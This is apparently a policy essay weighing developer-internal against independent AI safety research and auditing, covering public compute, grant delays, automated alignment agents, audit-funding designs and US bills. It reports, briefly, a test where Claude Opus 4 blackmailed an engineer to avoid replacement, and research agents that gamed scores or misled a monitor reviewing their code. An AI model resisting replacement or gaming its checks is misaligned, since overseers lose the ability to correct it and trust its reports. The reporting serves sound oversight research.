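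### Public computing

In January 2024, NSF and other US agencies launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers a shared source of compute. Researchers apply for time on existing government supercomputers or for services that companies have donated. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot began with far less.

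Company donations partly recreate the dependence on developers that a public service might remove. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, which is useful for scrutiny. Anthropic offered model access to ten researchers working on climate change. In each case the company set the amount and the subject. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to $35 million over five years. That money would cover coordination but not a frontier-scale supercomputer.

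*A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, made a more ambitious proposal. CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member countries fund jointly. The proposed equivalent would run publicly funded frontier AI systems for academics. Everyone would get some free access, and projects that needed more could apply for it.

Koukoulopoulos objects to private control because research data may be confidential, unpublished ideas could leak into a company's models, companies reward speed over understanding, and only a few selected scientists can use the strongest systems. Canada and the European Union could be founding partners, since both are already spending heavily on computing. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The EU is offering up to €10 billion for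 as many as seven large AI computing centres and expects this to attract at least €20 billion more.

The proposal is meant for scientific research rather than for testing AI companies, but it would still help safety researchers, who could study how a very capable model develops without asking a company for permission. However, a fault in the public model might not exist in OpenAI's or Google's models, and vice versa. The governments that funded the public model would also have a stake in its reputation, which would create the same conflict of interest as any other partnership.

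The options meet different needs:

| Option | Compute for training | Compute for testing | Developers' private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Small models | Yes, partly from company donations | No |
| Publicly funded frontier AI | Potentially up to frontier scale | Yes | No, only its own models |
| Safe harbor | No | No, but it makes testing released models safer | No |
| Grant to a developer | Yes, for the company's staff | Yes, for the company's staff | Outsiders get in only if the terms require it |
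| Legal duty to give access | No | No | Yes, within the law's limits |

### Paying developers or requiring access

Developers have better access to models and computing power, but this is mostly a reason to give outside evaluators access too. Google and OpenAI both did so without charging the evaluators. However, AVERI and METR had no right to demand access, choose the questions or publish everything they found. A public grant to a developer would give evaluators these rights only if its terms included them.

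Some governments have started to write such rights into law. Illinois passed an act in July 2026 that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company that hires its own auditor can still look for a lenient one. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested letting developers pay for audits but not choose the auditor. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends that national authorities certify evaluators, which would also reduce the company's control over who gets access.

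Developers can reasonably object that every additional visitor makes a leak more likely and that audits take up engineers' time. Enclaves may eventually reduce the risk of leaks, and the demand on engineers' time is a legitimate reason to pay developers something. For instance, a government could cover the cost of rebuilding a model's software so that an auditor can inspect all of it, a job that was too large for Google's pilot.

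General research support is much harder to justify on these grounds. A payment of $10 million would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it would buy outside researchers the compute for 25 investigations as large as METR's. The best reason to pay a developer is to fund research that only its own staff can do, such as changing how a frontier model is trained. Even then, the company might do the work without public money. OpenAI, for example, had strong reasons of its own to fix its training after the break-in.

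## Speed and freedom to publish inside the developers

A developer can also act on a safety finding much sooner than an outside group. If its staff discover that a model flatters users, they can change the training and release a corrected version. A professor who discovers the same thing can only publish it and hope the company responds. If the professor needs a public grant first, the company may have replaced the model before the study begins.

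In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it excessively flattering. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, faster than any grant-funded team could have done. But OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was off before the release. It had no specific test for flattery, its other measurements looked good, and it released the update anyway.

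### How long a public grant takes

Applicants to NSF waited an average of 6.5 months for a decision in 2025, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. The average was between 5.6 and 5.9 months in the previous four years, and NSF's target is now six months.

Suppose a team had applied in mid-December 2025 to study whether GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had just released, deceives its users. At the 2025 average decision time, the team would have heard back around the end of June 2026. By July OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol, and by early October it had prepared GPT-6.1 Astra. Assuming a year of research and three months of writing, the paper would appear in about October 2027, more than 21 months after the application. Journal review could delay it further, although computer scientists usually post their papers online first.

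The team could switch to a newer model when the money arrived, and a good test for deception may work on several generations of models. The delay most harms research whose value depends on a particular model, such as a study warning people not to use it yet.

Pauses in grantmaking can add to the delay from peer review. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks disruptions to federal grants, counted three pauses at NSF since President Trump took office that had nothing to do with a shutdown, a budget crisis or the start of a fiscal year. The latest was in June 2026, when the imaginary team would have been waiting for its answer. NSF has also tried to simplify its reviews. Since December 2025 it has required two outside reviews of a proposal instead of three and made panel discussions optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. This may save time,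 but fewer experts will check each proposal.

Outside researchers can work quickly if they already have money and access. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to apply for a grant to start, and they published their report in August 2026, the month after the break-in. But they could not change OpenAI's training, so the company still has an advantage in turning findings into fixes.

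### AI agents as safety researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that safety research can go much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they asked AI agents to invent training methods that would reduce ten known faults in small open models. Chen and Kirchner were at Anthropic, whose model Claude powered the agents, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley.

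| Failure | What the model does wrong | Open model used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that a user has disguised | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
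| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
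| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote up a proposed method as a short paper before it saw any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and built on one another's work.

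The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, not the 33% an ordinary average would give. This kept agents from specialising in one easy test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

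For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents never saw. The selected methods also helped models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at the same time in open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours and was paid $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. On all seven failures, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic.

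The agents had an advantage because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts at each failure, and because the scores are noisy, the top one is probably partly due to luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier developers might have had better ideas. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

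In a fairer test of human guidance, the agents started from one of the human ideas. Thirty such runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, the agents did not seem to need an experienced researcher to choose a direction for them.

An earlier experiment with Claude agents had similar results on a different problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers, recovering 97% of the performance lost by not having correct labels to train on. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

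Agents can measure their progress on both problems with a score, but much safety research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents working on vaguer questions could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model, believing that its agents had made it safe. Faster research would increase this risk if it left others less time to check the work.

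### Where this research could be done

Almost everything in the main experiment was available to a university. The target models are open, and Chen and colleagues have published their code and tests. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour costs $960 per failure. If each agent also used a chip throughout, at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, the cost would double to $1,920. All ten failures would then cost about $19,000, plus the literature surveys, monitoring and scoring, which is a small fraction of a standard $250,000 medical research grant.

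The agents were fast because they ran on a capable model, which outsiders can rent. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also released a free tool that lets an agent find and correct safety failures with little human help. Outside researchers would not need to work for a developer to run such agents, but they would still depend on one to keep selling them access to the model.

One part of the study did need a developer. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agents could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours they tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The scores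 cover only the ten failures, so they do not show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

It would be sensible for universities to develop methods on open models and for developers to try the promising ones on their own models. A developer can read a published method the day it appears and doesn't need a public grant to use it. Developers also have a commercial reason to use such methods, because customers prefer a model that doesn't deceive them.

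A safety team inside a company also doesn't automatically get the company's resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team got about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Its leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The team then dissolved. OpenAI disbanded a later safety team in February 2026, according to a Gizmodo timeline. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

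### A model of freedom and focus

Economists have studied more generally when research should move from universities to companies. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) starts from the difference between academics, who choose what to work on, and company scientists, who can be told what to do. Scientists value the freedom to choose, so universities can pay them less, but some of them will choose work with no practical use.

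In the model, a line of research has several steps and produces something valuable only if all of them succeed. The simplest version has one scientist at each step and five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the finished product.
- *p* is the chance that a scientist who does the useful work completes the step.
- *α* is the chance that a scientist who is free to choose will prefer the useful work.
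- *R* is academic pay.
- *z* is the extra pay a scientist would demand for certainly having to do the less appealing work.

A company always assigns the useful work. Its scientists will dislike that work with probability 1 − *α*, so it has to pay them *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. At the last step, its expected gain is *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*. A university's expected gain is *αpV* − *R*, because its scientist may choose something else. The company therefore does better when *pV*, the expected payoff from the useful work, is greater than *z*, the extra cost of getting a scientist to do work they dislike.

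The same rule applies to earlier steps, with *V* replaced by the value of reaching the next step. That value is smaller the further the research is from a product, because the later steps cost money and may fail. Universities should therefore do the early steps, if anyone should, and companies should do the later ones.

For example, suppose the first step of research is to find out why models invent sources, and the second is to turn the explanation into a training method worth $2 million. Each step takes a year and has a 50% chance of success if the scientist does the useful work. Academic pay is $100,000, *z* is $400,000 and *α* is 0.5, so the company has to pay $300,000.

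| Step | Value of success | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the training method | $2,000,000 | 0.5 × $2,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 | 0.25 × $2,000,000 − $100,000 = $400,000 |
| Find the cause | $700,000 | 0.5 × $700,000 − $300,000 = $50,000 | 0.25 × $700,000 − $100,000 = $75,000 |

The company should develop the method, because *pV* is $1 million and *z* is $400,000. Finding the cause is worth $700,000, the expected gain from the next step. Half of that, $350,000, is less than *z*, so the university should look for the cause.

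Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which Aghion and colleagues cite, gives some support to their assumption about pay. It suggests that scientists accept roughly 20% to 30% less pay for jobs with more freedom. But their economic model also assumes that a company and a university are equally likely to succeed at the same work. Where only the developer has the AI model or its training records, the university's chance may be close to zero, which strengthens the case for doing that research inside the developer.

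### When the result is bad news

The model has a larger omission that matters more for safety, because it assumes that success always produces something the company can sell. It also assumes that the company's owner cares only about money and gains nothing from other people learning about an idea. These assumptions are reasonable for drug development, but a successful safety study may reveal that the company's product is harmful.

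Suppose a developer's researchers could find out whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. If they found that it does, correcting the fault would gain the company $1 million in customer loyalty, while publishing the finding would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The company would profit most if it did the study, corrected the fault and kept quiet. Its users would benefit, but doctors, regulators and users of other companies' chatbots would not learn about the problem.

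Now suppose the only cure is to make the chatbot less engaging, which would lose the company more money than it gained. Its managers would do better financially to give the researchers another project. In the model, a company's advantage is that it can stop its scientists from pursuing unprofitable research. Here it would use that authority to stop research the public needs. An academic who found the question interesting could keep working on it and would normally publish the answer.

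### Three disputes over unwelcome work

The best-known dispute of this kind happened at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru said she would arrange a date to leave unless Google explained the review. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

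Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* went to internal review a day before it was due, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Peer reviewers ordinarily make such complaints, but Google, unlike a peer reviewer, could end an author's employment. The paper came out in March 2021. Two of its authors worked at the University of Washington, outside Google's control.

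Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses, and that at least one other member of the team had left.

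OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want them to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". His statement could mean offering solutions together with bad news or holding the news back until there is a solution.

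The team's position in the company gives some reason for concern because its head reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* points out, and that executive's job includes protecting OpenAI's reputation. Still, no published account identifies a specific finding that OpenAI blocked. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a programme for outside economists to study AI's effects on the economy. It may produce findings less welcome to OpenAI, although the researchers work on selected projects with the company.

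David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, objected to its pace. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when something goes wrong, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026) and wanted protections closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

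An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI also said it was tightening the security of its research systems and working more with outside testers.

Robinson's criticism applies directly to the speed argument, because he thinks quick correction is part of the problem. A company that can fix a fault in three days may feel less need to find it before release. Fixing a fault after release is tolerable when a chatbot flatters its users, but not when a model breaks into another company's computers.

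Resignations give a skewed picture of life inside a developer, since employees who publish without trouble rarely make the news. People who leave may also have other grievances, but those who stay have reasons not to complain. Before Robinson left, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

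### When developers publish bad news about themselves

Developers do publish damaging findings about their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a test in which the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of the trials, even when the replacement shared its values. News outlets around the world reported the result on launch day.

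In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave up immediate sales for safety. It shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The decision came in the same week as Robinson's essay and supports the company's reply to him. OpenAI had also disclosed that its own training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in.

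The automated researchers study also reports a result that is unflattering to Anthropic, which sells the model that cheated. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules.

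Rival developers have a clearer reason to look for faults in each other's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results from testing the other's models, an exercise listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. But two companies that expect to test each other again also have a reason to soften their criticism.

These examples show that developers also publish bad news, but most of them are about how a model behaved in a test. A company can present such a result as proof of its diligence and then try to correct the behaviour. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company could hardly have kept it secret. But if research finds that AI will eliminate a certain kind of job, the company can't fix that by changing the training, and governments may respond with taxes or regulation. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's staff complained about research on jobs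 while the company was publishing detailed reports on its models' misbehaviour.

### What to do inside and what to do outside

Research benefits most from being done inside a developer when its main result is a better model. Examples include changing how a frontier model is trained, testing versions of it during training, and responding to an attack. Speed matters a great deal in this work, which protects users even if the company never publishes it. But if the work stays secret, other developers whose models may have the same fault have to discover it for themselves.

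Location matters much less for research like the main experiment by Chen and colleagues. A university can run the same agents on the same open models, and it has less reason than a developer to hide methods that failed.

Research meant to help outsiders decide whether to trust a developer loses much of its value when the developer does it. Examples are a judgement that a model is safe to release, a review of whether managers followed their own safety rules, or a forecast of how many jobs the product will replace. Developers should still do such research for their own use, but readers cannot take the published results at face value, even if every one is honest. If a company carries out 100 studies, 60 of them reassuring, and publishes all of those but only half of the other 40, 75% of its published studies will be reassuring. An outsider could correct for this only by knowing about the 20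 unpublished studies.

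## Funding rules that could protect scrutiny

A government may still want to pay a frontier developer for research that only the developer's staff can do. Whether the payment weakens outside scrutiny depends partly on the rules that come with it. The government could bar the developer from choosing its auditor, reserve a share of the money for outside researchers, or make access and publication a condition of the grant. Congress could also require outside checks by law, regardless of who gets the money.

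Nobody has properly tested most of these rules in AI. The most rigorous evidence for any of them comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported that a factory had exceeded the limits could expect to lose the client.

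*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the rules for third-party auditors. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 473 plants to either the existing system or a new one.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The experiment assigned one at random |
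| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Re-checks | None as a matter of routine | A technical team re-measured a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | More accurate auditors earned more in the second year |

Under the existing system, the audit reports were very unreliable. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher. For particulates, the soot and dust in factory smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

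Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were also more truthful under the new one. This suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it accurately.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

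The experiment bears on the argument's second premise, that researchers with ties to an interested party report more favorable findings. Most of the medical evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways besides their funding. Duflo and colleagues assigned the new rules to plants at random, so the rules must have caused the difference. But they changed several rules together, and a government that copied only one of them might get much less of the benefit. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of its regular audit scheme.

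### What AI auditing could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A public agency or an independent fund would pay the auditor a fixed fee, so a developer could not reward a lenient report with another contract. Developers could still offer model credits, early access or jobs, so the rules would have to cover those too.

Random assignment is harder because it needs a large pool. Gujarat had hundreds of industrial plants that needed much the same measurements. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and few specialists who could examine them. Suppose four organisations are qualified to audit a particular developer, but one relies on the developer's credits and another has just hired two of its former managers. If the agency excludes both, only two remain, and the developer can easily guess which will be chosen. A random draw might also assign biologists to investigate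 deception. Choosing individual experts at random within each specialism and combining them into a team would make the pool larger.

Re-checks would suit some AI tests well. In Gujarat, the technical team could go back and measure the same chimney. Similarly, a second team of AI evaluators could rerun a random tenth of an auditor's tests if the developer kept the exact version of the model and gave both teams the same access. That should expose an auditor who had softened the results. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, and no second measurement can settle that, so a bonus for accuracy would be impossible to calculate.

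Gujarat's plants also had to meet legal limits, and a regulator could punish them if they didn't. American developers have no comparable federal limits on what their models may do, so an accurate audit could embarrass a developer or warn its customers without making the developer change anything.

### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay assessors without using public money. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. A developer that invested $50 billion would owe $25 million, more than three times what AVERI had raised at its launch.

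An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and assign them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. This design counters the second premise by cutting the financial tie between a developer and the people who test its models. It also partly counters the fourth premise, that nobody would replace lost public money.

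The formula could miss some of the companies it is meant for. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other firms, and rent does not normally count as capital spending. Google's data centres serve its search engine as well as its AI models, so Google would have to estimate how much of their cost to include. The contributions would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked an assessment could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, which would give the developers considerable say over the original rules.

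A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Brundage and colleagues list levies among several alternatives to payment by the audited company. The others include pools run by a regulator and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these models yet, because few studies have compared them.

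The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a useful precedent for mixing government and industry money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle manufacturers have funded it in roughly equal shares since 1980 to study how air pollution affects health. The sponsors do not control the findings. One scientific committee selects and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the finished work and publishes its comments.

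The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had found that people died earlier in cities with more fine-particle pollution, and the EPA relied on them when it set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 it reported that the team had largely confirmed the original results. This went against the interests of many of the companies that had opposed the limits.

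This arrangement guards against bias in the choice of questions as well as in the answers, because neither sponsor alone can drop a subject it dislikes. It worked partly because each sponsor needed evidence the other would accept. The EPA could impose expensive limits, and the manufacturers could fight them in court. AI developers have less to gain from an institute like this as long as no regulator can impose comparable limits on them. Its researchers would also need the developers' cooperation to study private models, whereas anyone can measure a city's air without the manufacturers' help.

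### A reserved share for outside researchers

A government could protect outside researchers more directly by setting aside part of every large AI programme's budget for them. The Human Genome Project did something similar. James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised in 1988 to spend some of its budget on the ethical, legal and social questions it would raise. The share began at about 3% and later rose to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum for the NIH part of the project in 1993.

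The money supported philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who would otherwise have had little access to a biology budget. Some of them studied whether insurers and employers might discriminate against people because of their genes. Their work helped inform a 2008 federal law that bars health insurers and employers from doing so.

Critics complained that the programme was tame. Its researchers applied for grants from the institute that was promoting the genome project, and they mostly studied how society should handle the results. Few asked whether the project deserved its priority over other research. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who had chaired the programme's advisory working group, later wrote that Watson told her he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. We can't judge the quality of the studies from Watson's motives, but an applicant who knew of them might well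 have hesitated to propose a study hostile to the project.

For AI, 3% of a programme that spends $1 billion a year would be $30 million a year. That is four times AVERI's launch funding, and it would arrive every year. It would pay for any one of the following:

- 120 research grants of $250,000 each
- 50 to 100 audits at the most basic level that Brundage and colleagues propose
- about 65 full-time auditors, at AVERI's planned cost per employee

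The same rule would have produced about $8.8 million from the first round of Genesis Mission awards, nearly as much as the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Reserving a share of the funding for outside researchers mainly addresses the first and fourth premises, since those researchers would gain money whenever the developers' programme grew. Whether it also protects researchers who ask awkward questions depends on who awards the grants. The office that runs the partnership with developers may favour researchers who are unlikely to ask such questions. A separate agency, or a board like the Health Effects Institute's, would have less reason to do so.

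Agencies can also meet such a target without raising their spending by the full amount. An agency that already gives outside safety researchers $20 million a year could relabel those grants, add $10 million and announce a $30 million reserve. To prevent this, Congress would have to require the reserve to come on top of what the agency spent on outside safety research before the programme began.

### Conditions on grants to developers

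An agency that gives a developer $10 million to find out why its models cheat on tests could attach conditions to the money. The developer would register its planned experiments before starting and publish all the results within six months of finishing. An outside team chosen by the agency would get the same model versions and training records as the developer. The developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but the agency would check what it removed.

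Registration and publication would make it harder for the developer to hide a bad result. The contract also partly weakens the third premise, that researchers with ties to the developer avoid unwelcome questions, because the agency sets the question.

Rules like these often go unenforced, however. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked more than 4,000 such trials for a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any of them.

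Holding back part of the grant would give a developer some reason to comply without a fine. But if the agency keeps $2 million until publication and the developer expects a bad result to cost it $50 million in sales, it will be better off forfeiting the money. Access for the outside team is therefore the most valuable condition, as long as it begins on the first day, because by the time the developer knows that the result is bad, the team has already seen the evidence and has the right to publish it.

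An agency that relies on a developer may not want to accuse it of breaking its contract, so an inspector general or another agency would be better placed to enforce the terms.

### The auditors promised to the White House

The Trump administration has so far relied on promises that are not tied to grants. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The original text gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models, an outside auditor, and a published plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls.

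The companies will also "aim to" have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

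If all six meet the December deadline, more developers will have outside auditors than ever before, which would be progress. But each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and the timetable includes no random assignment, central fund or re-checks. A company would meet the deadline whether it hired a demanding auditor and gave it full access or hired a lenient one for a few weeks. Developers followed through very unevenly on the commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

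The task force may leave even more to the companies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, could let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Consumer Reports had already told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. It asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set safety standards.

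### Licensed verifiers and government evaluators

Three proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
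|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | July version in committee; revised version announced in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with government approval before release | Newly introduced in the Senate |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Department would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and developers could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In BillTrack50's summary of the July version, these organisations would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety plans adequately reduce catastrophic risks.

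That version was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan announced a revision on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. They call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. A verifier would therefore mostly judge a developer against the developer's own plan.

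A licence partly addresses the second premise, since an organisation that writes dishonest reports could lose it. Much would still depend on who chooses and pays the verifier. An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier themselves, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Such a rule would not have fixed Gujarat's system, where auditors were under pressure because they hoped to win another contract.

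Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and a truly independent party verifies the records. An auditor who arrives after an incident has to rely on whatever records the company kept.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developer used them internally or released them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim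 and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

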